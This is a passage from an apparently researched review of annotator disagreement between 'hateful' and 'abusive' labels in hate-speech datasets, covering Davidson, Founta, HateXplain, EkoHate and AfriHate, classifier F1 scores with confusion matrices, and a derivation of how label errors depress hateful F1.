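Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from *soft labels*, which keep the proportions of the votes, so a post with two hateful votes and one abusive vote counts as 67% hateful and 33% abusive. The third had an output layer, or head, for each of the 106 annotators who labelled at least 50 training posts. Each head learned to predict one annotator's labels, and the classifier averaged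 the heads' predictions.

| Accuracy on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Contested posts with a hateful majority | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Contested posts with an abusive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

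All three classifiers did much worse on contested posts, and soft labels made no significant difference. The third classifier had the widest gap, 28 percentage points, but its average confidence on the boundary posts it got wrong was only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the classifier trained on majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads can erase minority views that individual heads have learned.

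They argue that the labels on these posts were never reliable, so the problem has to be fixed during annotation. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the "correct" answer for a contested post is the majority label. The first classifier gave the outvoted annotator's label on about 29% of contested posts, and each of these counted as an error. Contested posts may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as irony or unusual slang, so three classifiers built on the same language model could all do poorly on them even if the labels were perfect. The experiment measured accuracy rather than F1, so it does not show how much disagreement lowers F1 for either label.

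### Similar tweets with different labels

Another way to look for inconsistency is to find similar posts with different labels. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) did this for several datasets, including Davidson's and Founta's.

First they trained five classifiers and had each one predict labels for tweets outside its training data. They called a tweet "contentious" if at least three of the five got it wrong, so annotators may have agreed unanimously on a contentious tweet. For each contentious tweet, they then searched the dataset for the tweet with the most similar wording, giving more weight to rare words. If that tweet had a different label, they flagged a possible inconsistency.

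In Davidson's data, 760 of the 934 contentious hateful tweets had an offensive nearest neighbour. Awal and colleagues treat this as a sign that the two labels are hard to tell apart. But most tweets in that dataset are offensive, so even a randomly chosen tweet would usually have that label.

| Contentious hateful tweets | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour is abusive or "offensive" | 81% | 50% |
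| Share of that label in the whole dataset | 77% | 27% |
| Nearest neighbour is hateful | 14% | 12% |
| Share of hateful tweets in the whole dataset | 6% | 5% |

The Davidson result is barely above the base rate, and hateful neighbours are more than twice as common as chance would give. The Founta result is more telling, because contentious hateful tweets there have abusive neighbours almost twice as often as chance would predict. (Awal and colleagues count 27% of the Founta tweets as abusive and 14% as spam, while Verma and colleagues have these two figures the other way round. If Verma's vote averages are swapped as well, the average for abusive is 3.47 instead of 3.53, which hardly matters.)

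The method is also more likely to find inconsistencies because it starts from tweets that classifiers got wrong, and classifiers often go wrong when a tweet shares its wording with tweets from another class. A small change in wording can also justify a different label. Verma and colleagues give the example of a tweet labelled hateful that says "some women" are pathetic and need to grow up, and one labelled abusive that says nearly the same of "some people". Only the first is about a protected group. The labels in another of their pairs are harder to defend. A tweet whose author is "done with twitter" is labelled hateful, and a nearly identical one without the last two words is labelled abusive. Twitter is not a protected group, so the first label looks like a mistake.

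The clearest evidence comes from retweets. Awal and colleagues found copies of the same tweet in Founta's data with different labels. One tweet, which uses a swear word to argue that trans boys should play trans boys, is labelled hateful in one copy and normal in the other. In another pair, the same short homophobic insult is labelled hateful as a retweet and abusive as an original tweet. They report that more than 10% of the tweets are retweets and that most of those have inconsistent labels. They suspect that different people labelled the copies. Founta and colleagues wrote that they had removed retweets without new content, so either the filter missed many or the later, larger version of the dataset included them.

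A difference in meaning can't explain why identical texts received different labels, so this finding avoids the main weakness of the nearest-neighbour search. It doesn't explain why the two groups of annotators differed. Some may have been careless, or the vote may have been close enough that different people produced a different result.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Annotators disagree about the hateful and abusive labels for three main reasons. An annotator may be careless, a post may lack the context needed to understand it, or annotators may read a post the same way but differ on where abuse becomes hate (*threshold disagreement*).

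*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) has the largest count of the reasons annotators disagree. Five crowdworkers had disagreed about whether each of 2,574 English tweets was offensive, and a trained linguist recorded the most likely reason for each disagreement.

| Main reason for the disagreement | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity, such as political views or attitudes to swearing | 1,699 | 66% |
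| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm or metaphor | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Carelessness | 12 | 0.5% |

Annotators disagreed about whether these tweets were offensive, so the percentages may not apply to disagreements between abusive and hateful. The linguist also had to guess the reasons for disagreement from the tweets. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that this approach treats the annotator's identity as something one can infer from the post. The linguist might attribute disagreement over a tweet about Black Lives Matter to subjectivity because the topic is divisive, whatever the annotators thought. About 40% of the tweets had more than one likely reason, and a second linguist who checked 200 of them reached only moderate agreement with the first (kappa 0.59).

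In *Consistency is Key* (2023), two researchers tried to classify posts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, including 50 contested tweets from the dataset that Sandri and colleagues used. Their agreement score on those tweets was only 0.26. The researchers' final categories did not explain how much annotators agreed with each other or with their own earlier labels.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) instead had annotators review their own disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied and about whom. Annotators had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their mistakes and marked answers that differed but were equally right, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each side accepted as valid. Annotators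 know their own reasons better than an outside linguist does, but they may also be inclined to call a mistake a valid reading. The sample is very small, and none of the questions asked whether a comment was hateful or merely abusive.

### Carelessness

The rate of 12 careless cases in 2,574 is almost certainly too low for most datasets. That dataset had strict checks to exclude poor annotators, and Sandri and colleagues counted only obvious errors, such as an "offensive" label on a harmless remark about art. A careless vote on a borderline tweet would look like a difference of opinion, so they would not have counted it.

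Other datasets contain more visible mistakes. Besides the tweet against the Redskins' name, Davidson and colleagues found another that was labelled hate speech but only complained that curiosity is "a b\*tch". They thought coders might have mistaken curiosity for a person. Coders also missed some hate speech without slurs, including a tweet that called a group of people "subhuman trash".

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a much higher rate of questionable labels. Its classifier's predictions differed from the recorded labels on 597 of 1,922 *HateXplain* test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels (56%) problematic. Some posts labelled normal insulted people for their identity, some labelled hateful had no clear target, and the labels did not separate offensive from hateful posts consistently.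 The 56% figure does not apply to the whole dataset, because the researchers reviewed only those 597 posts. They also applied their own idea of hate speech, and two other experts might have judged the labels differently.

Screening annotators does not seem to remove most of the disagreement. For *HateXplain*, the researchers kept only the 253 of 621 people in a trial round who labelled accurately, but annotators still disagreed on about half of the posts. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), the source of the dataset that Sandri and colleagues used, found that posts with low agreement still helped to train classifiers for offensive language, which purely random votes would not have done. Carelessness therefore probably accounts for a minority of the contested posts in well-checked datasets, and an unknown share elsewhere.

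### Missing context

Annotators can't label some posts confidently from the text alone. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use among themselves. Whether a post containing one is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so careful annotators who have to guess may disagree.

Dialect can also cause disagreement. Davidson and colleagues noted that one spelling of a racial slur is common in African American usage, while another is more often hateful. An annotator who does not know the difference may mistake a friendly tweet for an attack. In Founta's project, 48% of the annotators came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, although all the tweets were in English. Some annotators probably had little experience of African American English, but Founta and colleagues did not report whether labels differed by nationality.

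*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites later work by Davidson in which classifiers trained on datasets like these were substantially more likely than expected to label tweets in African American English as abusive. This suggests that the sampling or the labels are biased against the dialect. It doesn't directly show that annotators disagree, since they would agree if they all misread the dialect in the same way.

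Sang and Stanton also describe an experiment by Cowan and Hodge that changed only the circumstances of an offensive remark. People found a public remark more offensive if the target argued back, but a private one more offensive if the target stayed silent. A dataset of single posts leaves out the setting and the target's response.

Missing context was the main reason for only 14% of the disagreements that Sandri and colleagues examined. It was also often a secondary reason for disagreements over tweets they classed as subjective, so it may have contributed to more than 14% of the total.

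Annotators can still disagree when they have context. Schouten and colleagues showed annotators each comment with the earlier part of its discussion. Agreement on whether a comment might be toxic ranged from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. The study did not include the same task without the discussion, where agreement might have been even lower.

### Different thresholds for hate

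The cause most specific to these two labels is that annotators set different thresholds for hatefulness. Two annotators can agree that the Belgian post insults a nationality and that its author was mainly annoyed about traffic, but still disagree about whether the insult is enough to make the post hateful.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the words that *HateXplain* annotators highlighted to justify a label. Annotators who disagree because one of them misread the post should tend to highlight different words, while those who differ only in their thresholds should highlight the same ones. They measured this overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words that both annotators highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them did. If one annotator highlights "idiots" and "country" and another highlights only "idiots", the similarity is 1/2.

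On boundary posts, 73.1% of the annotator pairs who chose different labels had a similarity of at least 0.3 between the words they highlighted, and 58.2% had at least 0.5. Many pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Average similarity was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that different thresholds explain the pattern better than careless reading does, though they accept that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise.

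The way *HateXplain* collected the highlights weakens this argument considerably. It first determined the majority label and then asked annotators to highlight words that could justify "the final class", so someone who had voted abusive may have been highlighting reasons for a hateful label. It tried to ask the people who had labelled the post, but some highlights came from people who had not. Overlap is also compatible with carelessness, because a person who skims a post and one who reads it closely will both notice the slur.

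Evidence that some annotators are consistently stricter than others would be better. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) found something close to this among 109 people who labelled sexist and misogynistic tweets. Their political views, personality and sexist attitudes affected what share of the tweets they called hate speech and how often they agreed with experts. In a survey of 170 people, Sang and Stanton found that age and personality were related to how annotators judged hate speech, but each person rated only one hateful and one harmless post. They also cite Roussos and Dovidio, who found that people with stronger anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see speech against Black people as a hate crime and more inclined to defend it as free speech.

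Annotators' threshold for calling a post hateful also varies with the target. The coders in Davidson's project tended to label racist slurs hateful and sexist ones only offensive, and *HateXplain* has a similar pattern. The most frequent targets of its hateful posts were African, Muslim and Jewish people. For offensive posts they were women, African people and gay people, and "bitch" was among the three words that annotators highlighted most. Some of this difference may exist because the attacks on women were milder on average.

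This habit causes disagreement only when some annotators have it and others don't, which the findings on sexist attitudes suggest is common. If three annotators all regard a sexist slur as only offensive, they will agree on the label even if the guideline counts gender as a protected characteristic, so high agreement can hide label noise.

Fixed differences between people can't fully explain the disagreement. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again two weeks later. The tweets were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 68.3% of the time and with their own earlier labels only 74.4% of the time. If each person had a stable threshold for offensiveness and read the tweets the same way twice, the second figure would have been close to 100%. A person may well change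 their mind about a tweet close to their threshold, and some may have paid less attention the second time.

To separate stable differences from such wavering, researchers need repeated labels from the same people, or at least some information about who they are. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of 135 datasets report no annotator demographics, and only three report political leanings. For most hate speech datasets, an outsider can't test whether the people who chose "hateful" differ systematically from those who chose "abusive".

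## How well do classifiers score on each label?

On the two Twitter datasets that come up most often, Davidson's and Founta's, classifiers reach an F1 of about 0.4 to 0.5 for hateful posts and about 0.9 for abusive ones. Newer models have raised the hateful score only slightly. On a few other datasets, classifiers score higher on hateful posts than on abusive ones, and hateful posts tend to be the larger group in those datasets.

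### Scores from 2017 to 2024

In 2017, Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on their own dataset of tweets. This simple classifier adds up weights for a tweet's words and other features. Its overall F1 was 0.90. For the hateful class, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of 0.51. This low score has little effect on the overall F1 because only about 6% of the tweets are hateful.

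The low precision comes from a small error rate on a very large class. The classifier labeled about 5% of offensive tweets and 2% of harmless ones as hateful. In 1,000 tweets from this dataset, about 774 are offensive, 168 harmless and 58 hateful. The classifier would wrongly flag about 39 of the offensive tweets and three of the harmless ones as hateful, and correctly flag about 35 of the hateful ones. More than half of the tweets it flagged as hateful therefore had a different recorded label. Davidson and colleagues were pleased with the 5% figure because keyword methods do much worse.

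Even 0.51 may be too high. The 2017 paper describes training the final classifier on the entire dataset and then using it to label every tweet, so it may have been tested partly on tweets it had already seen. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained another logistic regression on the same data, and it had a hateful F1 of 0.40 on the 20% of tweets they had held out. The 2019 classifier used only words and short phrases, while the 2017 classifier also used features such as sentiment and readability, which may also explain some of the difference.

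In *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, Malmasi and Zampieri (2018) used 14,509 tweets that they also credit to the Davidson project. A much larger share of these tweets (17%) was hateful. They trained 16 classifiers on different features, such as short strings of letters or words, and then trained another classifier to combine the results. F1 was 0.45 for the hateful label and 0.73 for the offensive label. The combined classifier labeled about 80% of tweets correctly, only two percentage points more than the best single classifier.

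Later language models such as BERT handle word order and context far better than these methods. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (Malik, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 classifiers, eight of them built on such models, but reported only averages over the classes. The best macro F1 was 0.76 on Davidson's data and 0.68 on Founta's. The per-class scores from the 2019 logistic regressions average 0.73 and 0.66, so the newer models gained only two or three points. The comparison is rough because the test tweets differed and the 2019 paper removed duplicate tweets with conflicting labels from Founta's data.

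In *EkoHate*, Ilevbare, Alabi and colleagues (2024) trained Twitter-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on a large collection of tweets, on Founta's dataset without its spam class. The model's F1 on the hateful class was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the logistic regression, which was also trained to classify spam.

| Study | Data | Model | Hateful share | Hateful precision | Hateful recall | Hateful F1 | Abusive precision | Abusive recall | Abusive F1 |
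|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Davidson | Logistic regression | 6% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Malmasi and Zampieri, 2018 | Davidson project, 14,509 tweets | Combined classifiers | 17% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2019 | Davidson | Logistic regression | 6% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2019 | Founta | Logistic regression | 5% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
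| Ilevbare and colleagues, 2024 | Founta without spam | Twitter-RoBERTa | 6% | – | – | 0.41 | – | – | 0.89 |
| Ilevbare and colleagues, 2024 | EkoHate, one run | Twitter-RoBERTa | 17% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The 2019 paper also covers datasets that have no separate abusive class. In the one by Waseem and Hovy, F1 was 0.76 for racist tweets and 0.71 for sexist ones. This dataset is probably also easier because most of its sexist tweets are about one Australian television show and most of its racist ones are about Muslims. Leaving out the abusive class doesn't guarantee a high score. In a third dataset, whose only labels are harassment and non-harassment, F1 for harassment was 0.26.

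### The EkoHate confusion matrix

Most papers report scores without the counts behind them, but Ilevbare and colleagues give both. Their dataset, *EkoHate*, contains 3,398 tweets sent by or to three candidates for governor of Lagos, Nigeria, in 2023. Most are in English, and the rest are in Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin or a mixture. Two annotators labelled the tweets and settled their disagreements in person, so the final labels don't come from a majority vote. The confusion matrix below shows how one Twitter-RoBERTa classifier labelled the 559 test tweets.

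| Recorded label | Predicted normal | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 173 | 5 | 7 | 185 |
| Abusive | 5 | 236 | 38 | 279 |
| Hateful | 8 | 38 | 49 | 95 |
| Total | 186 | 279 | 94 | 559 |

Of the 95 hateful tweets, the classifier found 49, called 38 abusive and called eight normal. It also called 45 other tweets hateful. With the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the three scores are:

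- Hateful: 98 / (98 + 45 + 46) = 0.52
- Abusive: 472 / (472 + 43 + 43) = 0.85
- Normal: 346 / (346 + 13 + 12) = 0.93

Of the classifier's 101 errors, 76 were confusions between abusive and hateful. Merging the two labels into one harmful class removes those 76 errors. The merged class then has 236 + 38 + 38 + 49 = 361 correct predictions, 12 false alarms and 13 misses, so its F1 is 722 / (722 + 12 + 13) = 0.97. A classifier trained on the merged label also averaged 0.97 over five runs. Twitter-RoBERTa can thus tell harmful tweets from normal ones with few errors in this dataset, but it labels only about half of the hateful tweets as hateful.

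Another of their experiments removed the abusive tweets from both training and testing. Hateful F1 then averaged 0.89 over five runs, compared with 0.55 when the abusive tweets were present. The test used the same 95 hateful and 185 normal tweets both times, so the abusive tweets account for the whole difference. (The 0.52 above is from a single run, and the scores varied by several points between runs.)

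Some of the errors are easy to understand. One tweet told somebody to leave Lagos and return to Anambra, another Nigerian state, and added an insult meaning "mad person". Its label was hateful, but the classifier predicted abusive, perhaps because of the insult. Another tweet, "There's bomb in your brain", mentions no protected characteristic. It may have been labelled hateful because the guideline counts threats of violence as hate, a rule a classifier would have to learn from examples.

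*EkoHate* also has a fourth label, *contempt*, for tweets that express strong dislike in a neutral tone, such as "You will still be voted out of office sir." The three-label experiment left these tweets out. With them included, the matrix for one classifier was:

| Recorded label | Predicted normal | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Predicted contempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 166 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 185 |
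| Abusive | 2 | 220 | 21 | 36 | 279 |
| Hateful | 5 | 35 | 42 | 13 | 95 |
| Contempt | 11 | 30 | 6 | 76 | 123 |

The classifier called fewer abusive tweets hateful (21 instead of 38), so hateful precision rose from 0.52 to 0.59. But it found only 42 hateful tweets instead of 49, and recall fell from 0.52 to 0.44. Hateful F1 barely changed, at 0.51, while abusive F1 dropped from 0.85 to 0.77 because the classifier often confused abuse with contempt. It called almost as many hateful tweets abusive as before (35 instead of 38). A label for politely worded dislike seems to have done little to help the classifier tell abuse from hate, perhaps because few tweets that could be either are polite.

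Ilevbare and colleagues also had five trained classifiers vote on each tweet's label. Macro F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.79 with three labels and from 0.70 to 0.72 with four. Voting helps most when classifiers make different mistakes, and these gains were small, so the five probably made many of the same ones.

### Scores in 15 African languages

The *AfriHate* datasets use the same three labels in 15 languages, but the share of hateful posts varies widely between languages. Muhammad and colleagues report per-class F1 for two models. They trained AfroXLMR-76L, a BERT-like model for African languages, on the data for all 15 languages together, and they prompted GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, with definitions of the labels and 20 labelled examples. Each score comes from a single run or a single prompt wording.

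| Language | Hateful share | Abusive share | AfroXLMR hateful F1 | AfroXLMR abusive F1 | GPT-4o hateful F1 | GPT-4o abusive F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 58% | 21% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Oromo | 46% | 13% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Amharic | 45% | 27% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Kinyarwanda | 27% | 24% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Swahili | 19% | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
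| Algerian Arabic | 13–15% | 49–62% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 13–15% | 49–62% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Twi | 11% | 84% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 11% | 49% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Somali | 8% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Xhosa | 6% | 42% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Hausa | 5% | 35% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Igbo | 5% | 70% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
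| Zulu | 3% | 43% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Yorùbá | 3% | 54% | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which of the two Arabic datasets is which, so their shares appear here as ranges.)

Hateful F1 is higher than abusive F1 in Tigrinya, Oromo, Amharic and Kinyarwanda, the only four languages where hateful posts outnumber abusive ones. In the other 11, abusive posts are more common and abusive F1 is higher, although the gap for GPT-4o in Nigerian Pidgin is less than one point. When Muhammad and colleagues trained a separate AfroXLMR model for each language, Hausa was the only clear exception to this pattern, with an F1 of 0.80 for hateful and 0.78 for abusive.

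GPT-4o did not train on these datasets, so a shortage of hateful training posts can't explain its lower scores on the hateful label. However, the mix of classes in the test data can still affect its precision.

Class size is a much poorer guide to the scores themselves. Hateful posts make up 5% of the Igbo data and 8% of the Somali data, yet AfroXLMR scored 0.91 on hateful posts in Igbo and 0.33 in Somali. Yorùbá and Zulu have almost the same number of hateful tweets, 150 and 147, but the scores were 0.12 for Yorùbá and 0.80 for Zulu. According to the paper, every test set has at least 100 posts of each class, which would leave no more than 50 hateful tweets in either language for training and validation. That was apparently enough for Zulu, whose hateful tweets are nearly all about ethnicity and so may share more vocabulary than the Yorùbá ones, which also attack people over politics, religion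 and other things.

AfroXLMR averaged a macro F1 of 0.78 over the 15 languages, and GPT-4o with 20 examples averaged about 0.71. The best open model in the comparison, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored below 0.60 with the same number of examples. Only macro F1 is available for the open models.

### Current language models

Papers on language models newer than GPT-4o (2024) often report only average scores. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen3 on 36 English datasets at once and tested them on several, including *HateXplain*.

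| Model | Macro F1 on *HateXplain* |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, trained on all the datasets | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, trained on all the datasets | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, trained on *HateXplain* alone | 0.69 |
| Best earlier result, a BERT model from 2022 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, prompted without training | 0.47 |
| GPT5-mini, prompted without training | 0.41 |

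The largest trained model beat the 2022 BERT model by less than one point. The prompted models did far worse, but their prompts named the three classes without defining them. GPT5-mini was not told what *HateXplain* annotators meant by "offensive" and "hate speech", so its score of 0.41 probably understates how well it could do with a good guideline. The paper mentions that the trained 4-billion-parameter model sometimes confuses hateful language with merely offensive language, but gives no F1 for either class.

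*To Jev or Not?* (2026) reports per-class F1 scores for four of the models it tested on *HateXplain*. Two of them, the commercial language model Sol and a "structured decision model" called Laya, had not been trained on the dataset. All four scored lowest on the *offensive* class, the reverse of the usual order.

| Prediction for the 548 offensive posts | Sol | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 42% | 46% |
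| Normal | 14% | 32% |
| Offensive (correct) | 44% | 22% |

These figures limit the F1 that Sol and Laya can reach for the offensive class. Even if every post they labeled offensive had the same label in the dataset, F1 could be no higher than 2 × 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.61 for Sol and 2 × 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.36 for Laya. The other two models were trained for the task and still scored lowest on this class, so a lack of training does not fully explain the low scores.

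*HateXplain* also fits the tendency for the larger of the two classes to score higher. It has slightly more hateful posts than offensive ones, but the difference is too small for rarity to explain the lower score on offensive posts. Its annotators also disagreed most about the offensive class.

### Training on one dataset, testing on another

If "hateful" means the same thing in two datasets, a classifier trained on one should recognise hateful posts in the other. Ilevbare and colleagues tested this with Twitter-RoBERTa, using *EkoHate* and Founta's data without the spam class.

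| Trained on | Tested on | Normal F1 | Abusive F1 | Hateful F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EkoHate | EkoHate | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Founta | EkoHate | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Founta | Founta | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| EkoHate | Founta | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

A classifier trained on *EkoHate* reached a macro F1 of 0.54 on Founta's data, but its F1 for hateful tweets was only 0.17, less than half that of a classifier trained on Founta's own labels. Ilevbare and colleagues conclude from the macro F1 that *EkoHate* transfers well to other datasets, but the normal class accounts for much of that average.

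Different definitions are one likely reason, since *EkoHate* counts attacks on political affiliation as hate and Founta's guideline doesn't list it. But the datasets also differ in topic, country and language, and the abusive and normal scores fell too. Transfer was also poor without an abusive class. A classifier trained to separate hateful from normal tweets about the 2020 US election scored 0.34 on hateful tweets in *EkoHate*, while one trained on *EkoHate* scored 0.89.

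Other cross-dataset studies change the labels first, so they can't test how well classifiers separate abusive posts from hateful ones. Malik and colleagues removed the offensive class from Davidson's data and merged the abusive and hateful classes in Founta's. Without the offensive class, Davidson's data was much easier to classify, and one classifier's macro F1 on it rose from 0.76 to 0.94. The same classifier scored 0.81 on Davidson's data after training on Founta's, but only 0.49 in the other direction, which is about what random guessing would give. About 85% of the posts in Founta's merged class had originally been labeled abusive, so for that class, a classifier trained only on hateful and harmless tweets was tested mostly on abusive ones.

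In *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) discard posts with labels such as "abusive" as ambiguous, then cut every dataset down to equal numbers of hateful and other posts. This makes the ten datasets easier to compare, but the first step removes the posts that classifiers most often confuse with hateful ones, so the resulting scores are a poor guide to performance on a three-class task.

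Training on many datasets reduces the loss in F1. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on *HateXplain* after training on all the other datasets, compared with 0.70 when *HateXplain* was included. The model scored 0.47 without any of this training, so some of what it learned about these labels from the other datasets also applies to *HateXplain*.

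### Where the errors go

When a classifier misses a hateful post, it usually labels the post abusive. In *EkoHate* this happened with 38 of the 46 missed hateful tweets. Malmasi and Zampieri found that their classifier often confused hateful tweets with offensive ones but labelled most harmless tweets correctly.

The kind of error a classifier makes on a post depends a lot on the post's words. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier tended to call borderline hateful tweets offensive if they lacked the slurs most typical of the hateful class, even when they contained other insults and an open threat. Hateful tweets that the classifier called harmless mostly had no slurs or swear words. One claimed that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. The classifier was also less reliable on rarer kinds of hate, such as attacks on Chinese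 people. Malmasi and Zampieri's classifier similarly called "Girls like you need to be 6 feet under" inoffensive, though annotators had labelled it hateful.

False alarms for the hateful class also come mainly from abusive posts, which account for 38 of the 45 in *EkoHate* and roughly nine in ten in Davidson's data. Many of the misclassified Davidson tweets contained several slurs used in everyday talk, and some quoted rap lyrics. Classifiers trained on Davidson's and Founta's data also mark tweets in African American English as hateful, and not only as abusive, more often than other tweets. In the 2019 paper by Davidson and colleagues, the classifier trained on Davidson's data marked 4.9% of tweets by people who mostly wrote in that dialect as hateful, against 1.9% of tweets by people whose language resembled that of white Americans. For Founta's data the figures were 11.1% and 6.1%. Nobody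 had labelled these tweets, so the percentages are not error rates, but the researchers had expected racist language to be more common in the second group.

A moderation system that removed every *HateXplain* post that Sol or Laya classified as hateful would also remove more than 40% of the posts that annotators judged offensive but not hateful.

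## How much of the low hateful score comes from ambiguous labels?

Ambiguous labels can lower a classifier's hateful F1 in two ways. Errors in the test labels make some correct predictions count as mistakes, and errors in the training labels can teach the classifier the wrong distinction. In theory, modest error rates can cause a large loss. The loss in real datasets is harder to measure, because posts with doubtful labels tend to be hard to classify for other reasons too.

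### Errors in the test labels

Suppose a classifier follows the guideline perfectly. Under the guideline, H test posts are hateful and A are abusive. The annotators labelled a share *a* of the hateful posts as abusive, a share *b* of the abusive posts as hateful, and every normal post correctly.

The classifier calls all H hateful posts hateful. The recorded label matches for H(1 − a) of them, and the other aH count as false alarms. The classifier also calls bA posts abusive that the annotators recorded as hateful, and these count as misses. Putting the three numbers into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives:

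hateful F1 = 2H(1 − a) / (H(2 − a) + bA)

A test set of 1,000 posts with roughly the class mix of Davidson's data would have 60 hateful, 770 abusive and 170 normal posts. Suppose *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.03.

| Recorded label | Predicted normal | Predicted abusive | Predicted hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 170 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Abusive | 0 | 747 | 12 | 759 |
| Hateful | 0 | 23 | 48 | 71 |
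| Total | 170 | 770 | 60 | 1,000 |

Hateful F1 is 96 / (108 + 23.1), or about 0.73, even though the classifier made no mistakes. Abusive F1 is 0.98 and accuracy is 0.965, so the problem is hard to see from either of those scores.

The 3% error rate lowers hateful F1 more than the 20% rate does, because it applies to almost thirteen times as many posts. If the annotators' only error had been recording 20% of hateful posts as abusive, hateful F1 would be 0.89. It would be 0.84 if their only error had been recording 3% of abusive posts as hateful.

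The loss is larger when hateful posts are rarer. With 30 hateful posts, 800 abusive ones and the same error rates, 24 hateful posts keep their label and 24 abusive posts are mislabeled as hateful. Half of the posts labeled hateful are then abusive, and the perfect classifier's hateful F1 falls to 48 / (48 + 6 + 24), or about 0.62. Its abusive F1 is still 0.98.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula for two classes. If a labeller matches the majority label with probability *p*, and a share *m* of the items are positive, the expected F1 is 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p). The formula above reduces to this one when there are two classes and *a* and *b* both equal 1 − p. When *p* is 0.9, expected F1 is 0.90 if 50% of the items are positive, 0.64 if 10% are, and 0.15 if 1% are. Expected accuracy is 90% in all three cases.

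They compared the formula with the scores of three radiologists, whose readings of chest X-rays they checked against the majority label of five others. On images where the five agreed almost completely, the three averaged an F1 of 0.89 for findings present in at least a tenth of the images. Including rarer findings lowered the average to 0.71.

Kulatilleke and Samarakoon (2022), in *Empirical study of Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Metrics behavior*, found the same pattern by simulation. Their motivating example was credit card fraud, where the positive class can be well under 1% of the data. They generated 10,000 labels, treated them as the output of a perfect classifier, and flipped some at random to imitate annotation errors. As they flipped more labels, F1 fell faster when the positive class was rarer.

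Hateful F1 is 0.4 to 0.5 on Davidson's and Founta's data. For label errors alone to explain a score of 0.45, 55% of the recorded hateful labels would have to be wrong. This assumes that as many hateful posts are labeled as something else as other posts are labeled hateful, in which case a perfect classifier's hateful F1 equals the share of recorded hateful labels that are correct.

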